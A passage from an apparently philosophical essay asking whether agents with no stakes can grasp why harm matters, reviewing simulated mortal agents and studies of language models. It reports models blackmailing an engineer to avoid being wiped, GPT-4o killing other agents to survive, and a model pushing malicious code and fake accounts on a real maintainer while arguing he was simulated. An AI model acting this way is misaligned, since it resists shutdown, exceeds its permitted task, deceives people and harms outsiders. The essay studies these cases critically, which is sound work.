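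Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the step to care more directly in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulating pairs of agents that each needed food. In the simplest version, only one agent, the possessor, could reach the food, and at each step it either ate or passed food to its partner. An agent with high energy had a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and stayed there until it ate. Some possessors could see their partner's energy level. Others couldn't, but half of their partner's drive was added to their own, so the partner's hunger counted as partly theirs. A third group could see the partner's energy level and also had the added drive.

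When the agent holding the food could only see its partner's need, it rarely shared, and did no better than an agent that saw nothing. When its own drive included the partner's, it kept both agents fed. If it couldn't see the partner's energy level, it passed food often as a precaution, and if it could, it passed food mainly when that level was low.

In another version, both agents moved around a field, and either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each agent therefore stood to gain from keeping its partner in good condition, but sharing still appeared only when Yoshida and Man coupled the drives. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work in their favour, and it does show that coupling leads to sharing. But they argue that care can grow out of shared vulnerability, and these agents were vulnerable, depended on each other and still didn't share until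 the designers added the partner's hunger to the formula. A defender could reply that the simulations were too simple for agents to discover that helping benefits them in the long run, which may be right but is so far only a conjecture.

Another experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite has the same difficulty. An agent designed to keep its future as varied as possible gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move about more. It did so when its designers had included the pet's states among those it was trying to vary.

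Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the food-sharing test with a much smaller program in which every calculation can be inspected. The possessor switched from eating the food to passing it once the partner's distress counted for about 0.91 times as much as its own. It then ended with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task, where the possessor had to fetch food and carry it down a corridor, even strong coupling did not save the partner once Sanyal made both agents use more energy. Sanyal also acknowledges that without coupling, the partner's state could not affect the possessor's choices. The failure of mere observation in this program therefore follows from its design.

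These experiments distinguish unusually well between predicting and being moved to act. Some possessors could see their partner's hunger, but this made no difference to what they did, even though they could also die in the simulation. None of this bears directly on understanding, because no agent had to explain why hunger was bad or apply the reason to a new kind of harm.

### A speaker that can die

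In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simulated agent that uses language to stay alive. They turn Birhane and McGann's three conditions for linguistic agency (a body, participation and precariousness) into properties that engineers can build and test. Their Embodied Mortal Agent starts life with a health of 350, which can only fall, and its life ends when its health reaches zero.

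In each round, one of several partners makes a request, worded either politely or as a transaction. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and ask for protection in exchange, refuse but still appeal, or refuse in silence. Answering does 1.75 units of damage, appealing without answering does 0.25, and silence does none. Ageing does another 4 units unless the partner decides to protect the agent. All damage increases as health falls, up to double. At these rates, an agent that stayed silent and got no protection would last about 60 rounds. Answering does less damage on average than silence if the chance of protection is above 1.75/4, or about 44 per cent.

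The agent starts with an accurate model of how its body works, but it has to learn which words get which partners to protect it. It counts how partners responded to each action after similarly worded requests, then compares actions by how many more rounds it can expect to survive. In one simulated society, partners tended to protect an agent that appealed after a polite request or offered an exchange after a transactional one, while in another the pattern was reversed.

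Chen and Chen raised 200 agents for 60 rounds each, then another 200 to check the results. The agents started with no preference but came to favour, by about 20 percentage points, whichever kind of answer worked in their own society, even with new requests from partners they hadn't met. The preference disappeared when Chen and Chen scrambled which wording went with which outcome in an agent's records. The agents survived about one and a half rounds (5 to 6 per cent) longer when they used what they had learned about wording and partners.

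The agent's health affected its choices only slightly. Chen and Chen compared what the agent would do with 50 rounds left and with one round left, then repeated the comparison with its health hidden from its decisions. Health accounted for a shift of about 5 percentage points in how often it chose the various actions. The effect is probably this small because the design makes frailty increase the damage from speaking and from ageing by the same factor, so the balance between them hardly changes until the agent is close to death.

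For the most important comparison, Chen and Chen copied each grown agent into three versions. In the first, damage carried over from round to round until the agent died. In the second, the agent took damage during each round, but its health was restored to its earlier level before the next. In the third, the agent took no damage. The second and third versions worked for a score instead, earning 4 points for protection minus the damage the chosen action would have done.

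All three versions still responded to the wording of requests, and in each, giving the right kind of answer instead of the wrong one raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. In the version whose health was reset, this changed the agent's expected life at the end of the round but not at the start of the next. Chen and Chen treat this as evidence of what precariousness contributes, but resetting an agent's health removes any difference in its health, so no other result was possible.

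The effect on choices is more informative. Being close to death changed the mortal agents' choices by 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points more than it changed the others'. Even this small difference is hard to attribute to mortality, because the versions without lasting damage also had a different goal. The two goals were similar in practice, though, because except near death, the score ranks the four actions in almost the same order as expected remaining life does. The mortal agents therefore had nearly the same reasons for choosing one action over another as agents that could only lose points, and they behaved in nearly the same way.

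All the copies had done most of their learning as mortal agents, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent with nothing to lose from the beginning would have learned equally well. It probably would have, though, because the agent learns by counting responses, and the counts don't depend on its health. A mortal agent might try different actions and so collect different records, but an experimenter could give those records to an agent that couldn't die.

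This agent also shows little sign of understanding why its death would matter. It estimates how long it will live and acts on the estimate. Its appeals for help are fixed text that the program inserts after choosing an action, so they aren't the agent's own explanation of why it needs protecting.

### Whether a simulated death is a real loss

These results strengthen the objection that health in a simulation is just another number for a program to optimise. The hungry agent in Keramati and Gutkin's model would behave the same way if its programmer had written a table of points in which a meal earned 800 at one energy level and −400 at another. We wouldn't say that the table gave the agent needs. The table makes training pressure depend on a variable, and calling that variable "energy" doesn't make running out of it bad for the program.

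Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that death has too little consequence in ordinary simulations. A program that "dies" in a video game starts the next game intact, and may have learned from the experience. They define a mortal agent as one that can enter a state from which, according to its own model of the world, it cannot continue, and which nobody undoes by resetting the agent. They also want damage to affect the agent's sensors, limbs and decision-making system, so that a damaged agent is less able to look after itself.

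Chen and Chen give a similar answer. They agree that labelling something "death" achieves nothing, and think the damage has to persist and change what the same agent can do next. Persistence changes how a system works, but it isn't enough to make anything bad for the system. A program that simulates a company can carry losses from year to year and stop when the money runs out, but no one thinks bankruptcy is bad for the program.

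The experiment also depended on copying the agents. Chen and Chen could save an agent, let one copy die and continue with another, so death was irreversible for the copy but not for the researchers. This doesn't settle whether death was bad for the copy, because if a vet could copy a sick dog, the first dog's death would presumably still be bad for it. But our reasons for thinking that things can be good or bad for a dog don't depend on how hard it is to replace, and we lack those reasons for these agents.

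Chen and Chen acknowledge that their agent's body is simulated, that a single number represents its health, and that it does not produce or maintain itself as an organism does. They propose attaching a similar agent to a physical body that wears out. Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic learning already works in a real robot. If a robot's motor wore out, the damage would be more than a number, but a sceptic could still ask why it matters to the robot, since cars wear out too. As with the bacterium, showing that the robot needs something would not show that it cares about it.

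### Machines that try to stay alive

The other main objection is that successfully building such a learner might be dangerous. A machine that tries to preserve itself may resist being switched off or corrected, and its interests may conflict with those of the people who run it. Researchers already worry about behaviour like this in ordinary language models, which nobody built to have needs.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is a risk, but reply that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, might be more dangerous. They think vulnerable machines could be easier to correct because they would share some of our priorities, and easier to understand because they would face the same predicament as we do. They also expect that a machine would be wary of drastic actions once it had learned how hard some things are to undo.

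Keramati and Gutkin's model offers limited support for that last claim. Suppose its agent is 50 units below its set point and can have either 20 units of food for certain or an even chance of 40 or nothing. With the squared drive, the certain meal is worth 1,600 and the gamble only 1,200 on average, so the agent chooses the certain meal. But the calculation includes only the agent's own energy, so it would not make the agent careful about a gamble in which someone else might starve.

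The reply about shared priorities is weaker, because people who share a predicament may still compete, as people in a lifeboat may fight over the water. Yoshida and Man's possessors needed food, as their partners did, and ate it themselves. Chen and Chen's agent, on a very small scale, behaves much as the objection predicts. It learned which appeals would get its partners to protect it, and gave the answer they asked for in only about 70 per cent of rounds. Agents that ignored wording and partners did so in 77 per cent. Chen and Chen list the governance of such systems as a subject for future work.

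If care has to come from coupling, it may not require self-preservation. Yoshida and Man's formula adds the agent's own drive and its partner's as separate terms, so designers could remove the first and keep the second. In theory, an agent holding food would then pass all of it on, driven only by its partner's need. It would have nothing to lose in the sense that the argument from selection requires, because even if it starved, its own hunger would never count against its actions. A defender could still say that the partner's hunger had become the agent's own stake.

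## Language models that can say why an action matters

The agents in those simulations had needs of a sort but could not explain why those needs mattered. Large language models are nearly the opposite. A current model can explain why blackmail is wrong, mention the victim's fear and loss of privacy, and usually apply the same points to a new case. Training pressure shaped the model, but its errors never put it in danger.

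Language models learned from the writing of people who had a great deal to lose, so they are not a clean test of the causal claim. They can still show whether a learner that faces no threat acts on the reasons it gives.

### Good conduct with and without the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its own models and other companies' sometimes behaved very badly in tests with fictional scenarios. In one test, a model handled a company's email and had the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the emails that a man called Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train its models not to behave this way.

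Their main figures are for Claude Sonnet 4 and average the results of three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 dilemmas that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. This training text ran to 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

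Next, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model writing the example answers, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its actions. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

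Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives the user for what it chooses or suggests, not the private working that many models write before answering, which the researchers had turned off in these examples. The result is therefore about how training affects explanations, and it doesn't show that the explanations describe how the model reached its choices.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of adding reasons to conduct. In one answer written without the extra instructions, the model refused to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its own integrity, which is a reason of a kind. In one written with them, the model refused to alter performance records because it opposed deception, had to keep to established rules, and had read an email warning that such changes were grounds for dismissal. It came closest to naming a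 harm when it mentioned its goal of protecting donor materials. A learner could pick up from this answer that falsifying records is forbidden without learning why it is bad. Kutasov and colleagues also say that in answers written without the instructions, the model often ignored the chance to misbehave. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from examples in which the model noticed the temptation and turned it down.

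### Advice for someone else's dilemma

The most efficient training material looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude only had to discuss a choice that the user would make.

In one example, a security designer for a power grid says that cyberattacks now move faster than the staff who must approve any large defensive measure. The designer wants to let automatic defences do more without approval, but an automatic response once accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a figure and asks what went wrong that time. It suggests letting the system take small, easily reversed steps on its own and keeping human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage. The reason for this advice concerns consequences, and somebody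 who understood it could apply it in other fields.

Training on 3 million tokens of such advice cut the rate of misconduct to about 1 per cent. Training on dilemmas resembling the tests could do as well, but it took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

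To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left out one at a time. Claude had written the dilemmas and then improved them. Without the improvement, the rate was 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Claude had also answered each dilemma and then rewritten its answer to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

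That fits poorly with the simple view that the reasons produced the effect. The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and they presumably contained reasons too. Perhaps the rewriting improved the reasons, but it may have mattered more that it brought the answers closer to the character the constitution describes.

The adviser in these conversations was Claude Sonnet 4. Before the training, it could already write the explanations it would later learn from when it had the constitution and a chance to revise, but it still went wrong about one time in five in the tests. The training may therefore have changed what influenced the model's behaviour more than what it could explain. As with the networks that learned to experiment by imitating a program, the immediate teacher had nothing to lose, though people wrote the constitution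 and most of the text the teacher had been trained on.

### Reasons, a character or better-fitting text

Hills says that someone who understands must be able to handle a similar case, and the advice results seem to meet that requirement. The model went from discussing other people's choices about power grids and copyright disputes to making its own choice about blackmail. In one answer to the email test after the training, the model went through five options. It rejected blackmail because that would violate a man's privacy, manipulate him by threats and put the model's own preservation above acting with integrity. It then accepted the wipe as a legitimate decision by the company. A model without the training noticed that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because the stakes were high.

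If this is a grasp of reasons, the model developed it without facing any threat. The wipe appeared only in an invented email, and the training made certain answers more likely without benefiting or harming the model.

But the same results would follow if the model had learned a character. New recruits often pick up how people in their regiment behave, and can then guess what a good soldier would do in situations that no one has mentioned, without knowing the reasons for much of it. Several of the other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues fit this reading well. The researchers trained models on articles and podcast transcripts about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, before teaching them to hold conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though many of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and showed an AI setting boundaries or staying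 calm in a difficult conversation.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the models which remembered the constitution best also answered open questions in its spirit more often and did better on the blackmail test. This suggests that such training doesn't just teach a model to recite the constitution without acting on it, which is one worry about it. Yet the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had learned a good deal about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character as their own.

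A third possibility is that the training changed which text tends to follow which. In human writing, a person who lists everyone a threat would hurt usually doesn't then send it. A model that has learned to open with such a list may go on to behave well because good behaviour is the usual continuation. On this account, the explanation does affect the choice, but only by making some continuations more likely than others.

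These readings overlap. A decent character usually includes some grasp of reasons, and written human reasoning is also text. We can't use the misconduct rates to choose between the readings, because the rates should fall under each of them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work. For example, they suspect that stories about psychological health matter, but allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

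They also report that the training helped more when an instruction to stop at nothing preceded the good answers. That instruction contains no reason for behaving well. Training with it may have taught the model to resist bad instructions, which is useful but closer to strengthening a habit than to explaining the reasons for it.

### An attack on a real person

Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so Claude Mythos 5 presumably received such training. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real programmer during a test conducted by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that examines advanced AI models.

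UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. According to the report, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations, and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

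During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was deceiving as part of the exercise. This might have been an honest mistake, since the network was simulated and hacking exercises sometimes include invented people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model carry on, with another program generating the internet's responses, or asked it about the situation.

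With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A plain prohibition stopped the model in most runs, while telling it that it would be hurting a real person, the maintainer, stopped it in none. The model could point out that harm when asked but went ahead anyway, which resembles the patients who worked out which decks of cards were bad and kept choosing from them.

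Unlike those patients, who knew the facts while they were choosing, Mythos 5 often talked itself out of believing the facts. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, and suspect that the model's training had favoured finishing tasks, though they had no access to that training. Anthropic found similar behaviour in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation.

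This does not show that Mythos 5 never understood why the attack mattered, or that its correct answers were imitation, because people who have mortal bodies and plainly understand such things also reason this way. A driver who is late for a train decides that the light was still amber, even though he is risking his own life. A landlord who needs the rent persuades himself that the boiler is probably safe, although he could explain carbon monoxide poisoning.

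It is also unclear which stake would have helped. Fear of prison might have held a human hacker back, but that fear is about the hacker's own future and doesn't explain why deceiving the maintainer is wrong. Concern for the maintainer would be more relevant. It may also have an advantage over a stated reason, because a feeling can interrupt people who haven't stopped to think, as pain makes a baby pull its finger from a pin. Mythos 5 had to consider the harm without such a prompt, and frequently didn't. When the models in these experiments attacked, between 11 and 57 per cent of their runs, depending on the model, included any thought about harm to real people. This is probably the incident's best support for the view that a learner with nothing to lose is missing something, though it concerns what prompts a learner to use its understanding.

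### Differences between models with equally little to lose

Six of the seven models in the follow-up often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises, each of which made it possible to attack somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and two never did. None of these models had a body or a life to lose, so the absence of such stakes can't explain why their rates differed.

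The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Some mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mainly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. Someone who doesn't rob a house because the door is locked isn't acting out of concern for the owner. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that hold back for practical reasons might attack more often where it is easier.

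The low rates are hard to interpret, however. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and they may have behaved well for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and the company disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model stated that the results it was seeing were made up. If a model believes there is nobody to harm, its attacks may not show that it is indifferent to harm.

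The failure may have occurred because the training did not carry over to every setting. Kutasov and colleagues trace the earlier blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not prepare models to act on their own. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may similarly have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. On either account, a model can have the abilities that Hills lists in one setting and fail to use them in another. People have such lapses too. Whether this counts as understanding with a lapse or as partial understanding depends on how much one expects of understanding.

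### A world in which agents could die

In Anthropic's tests, the models had a goal that a shutdown would stop them from reaching. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave the models no such goal. They had language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid, in a simulation based on an older one called Sugarscape. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and finding food added 50. The instructions listed the possible actions, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing other agents to take their energy. Masumori and Ikegami told each agent that it would die if its energy fell below zero, but they didn't tell it to stay alive.

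In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials. One agent wrote to the other, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Two of Google's Gemini models attacked in half their trials. Two Claude models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials, although this could make it die sooner.

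In another version, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always set off when the route was safe, but did so in only 33 per cent of trials when it had to cross poison that the instructions described as deadly. Three other models set off across the poison every time, and got about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models something like a survival instinct, because that writing is full of the ways people stay alive. The evidence for this is thin, since all the percentages in these two experiments are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model in each condition. Refusing to cross the poison may also be a sensible way to do the task, because a dead agent can't bring back any treasure.

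Adding one sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 per cent. This makes more sense if GPT-4o was responding to a stake that it had only read about, because the sentence changed only the description. In both conditions, the agent's energy was a number in a simulation, and the model would answer the next request whether or not the agent died. If GPT-4o had something to lose, one sentence could hardly have taken it away. Masumori and Ikegami instead take the drop as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real instinct, because a player who knows that it is only a game has no need to kill to live.

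### Inherited and emulated stakes

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, say that language models have only "as-if" stakes, because they have no needs and no stake in their own continuation. Some of these stakes exist only in the current instructions, such as a rule that matching another player's choice earns 100 points. Others come from training and persist across conversations. Anagnou and Salge call these emulated stakes and compare them with the stakes that people inherit through evolution and culture.

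The main example is agreeing with a group. In one experiment, a model reads that several participants all gave the same wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly alone, and it often switches to their answer. A person in a similar situation may be afraid of looking foolish, but the model's fellow participants are only lines of text and can't form an opinion of it. In another experiment, five of six models agreed with their colleagues more when they read that the vote would not be secret, or that it would count in a performance review, though no one was going to review them.

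Anagnou and Salge think that evolution gave people such tendencies because they helped people who lived among others able to reward or punish them. Parents, friends and colleagues then keep these tendencies going. A model copies the tendency from people's writing without the pressure that gave it a purpose, so it may conform where conforming does it no good. This large difference in origin need not make the model's understanding of conformity any worse, since a person can learn why soldiers obey orders without ever having to obey one.

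They also consider whether later training, in which people reward the answers they like, gives a model real stakes. They reply that a dog trained to sit for a treat already wants the treat, whereas a model in training has no stake except the reward its developers define. This is roughly the distinction between felt stakes and training pressure.

They deliberately define a stake by behaviour. An agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat, and they make no claim that anything is good or bad for the agent. By this standard, GPT-4o had a stake in its energy, though they regard the grid experiment as weaker evidence than the conformity experiments. They think death probably has bad associations in the text that models learn from, so a model is more likely to predict actions that avoid it. They don't consider this a biological survival instinct.

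An emulated stake can change what a model does, but this doesn't show that the model understands what the stake is for. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour when neither of them could find food, so killing it would have delayed GPT-4o's own death by only a few steps. Anagnou and Salge also warn that a model may respond to a penalty by apologising and promising to change, then do the same thing again, so they would measure what agents do and set aside what agents say about it.

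### Acting out a story

A sceptic can explain much of this behaviour by saying that models act out whatever story they are in. Many science fiction stories feature machines that fight to survive, and an AI finding a compromising email just before its shutdown is a familiar way for one to begin. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where Claude's safety training was too thin, it treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a different name. Training it on 14 million tokens of new stories in which the AI behaved well improved its behaviour.

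The effect of the name is hard to explain if the model was acting only on its understanding of why sabotage is wrong, since sabotaging cancer research is equally bad whatever the saboteur is called. The effect suggests that the model behaved well partly because it was playing a role.

But playing a role doesn't rule out understanding. An actor with a script can play a chess champion without knowing the rules, but an actor who has to win a real game must be able to play chess. The adviser to the power grid had no script for that conversation, and its advice was good enough to be useful. If a model can only play a wise adviser by working out which measures are easy to reverse and who would lose power, then a model that plays the role well has worked those things out.

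The sceptic's reading casts more doubt on the idea that the reasons affect the model's behaviour. An actor who plays a murderer still has his own views about murder, but a model may have no settled views apart from its roles. In that case, a reason would affect what the model does only while it was playing someone who cared about that reason.

The reading fits the attack on the programmer less well. It explains why Mythos 5 called the maintainer a simulated person, since hacking exercises often include invented employees. But an actor who learns that the knife is real normally stops, whereas Mythos 5 read up to 16 indications that the maintainer was real and carried on as before. A pull towards finishing the task, which people with deadlines also feel, explains that better than playing a part in a story does.
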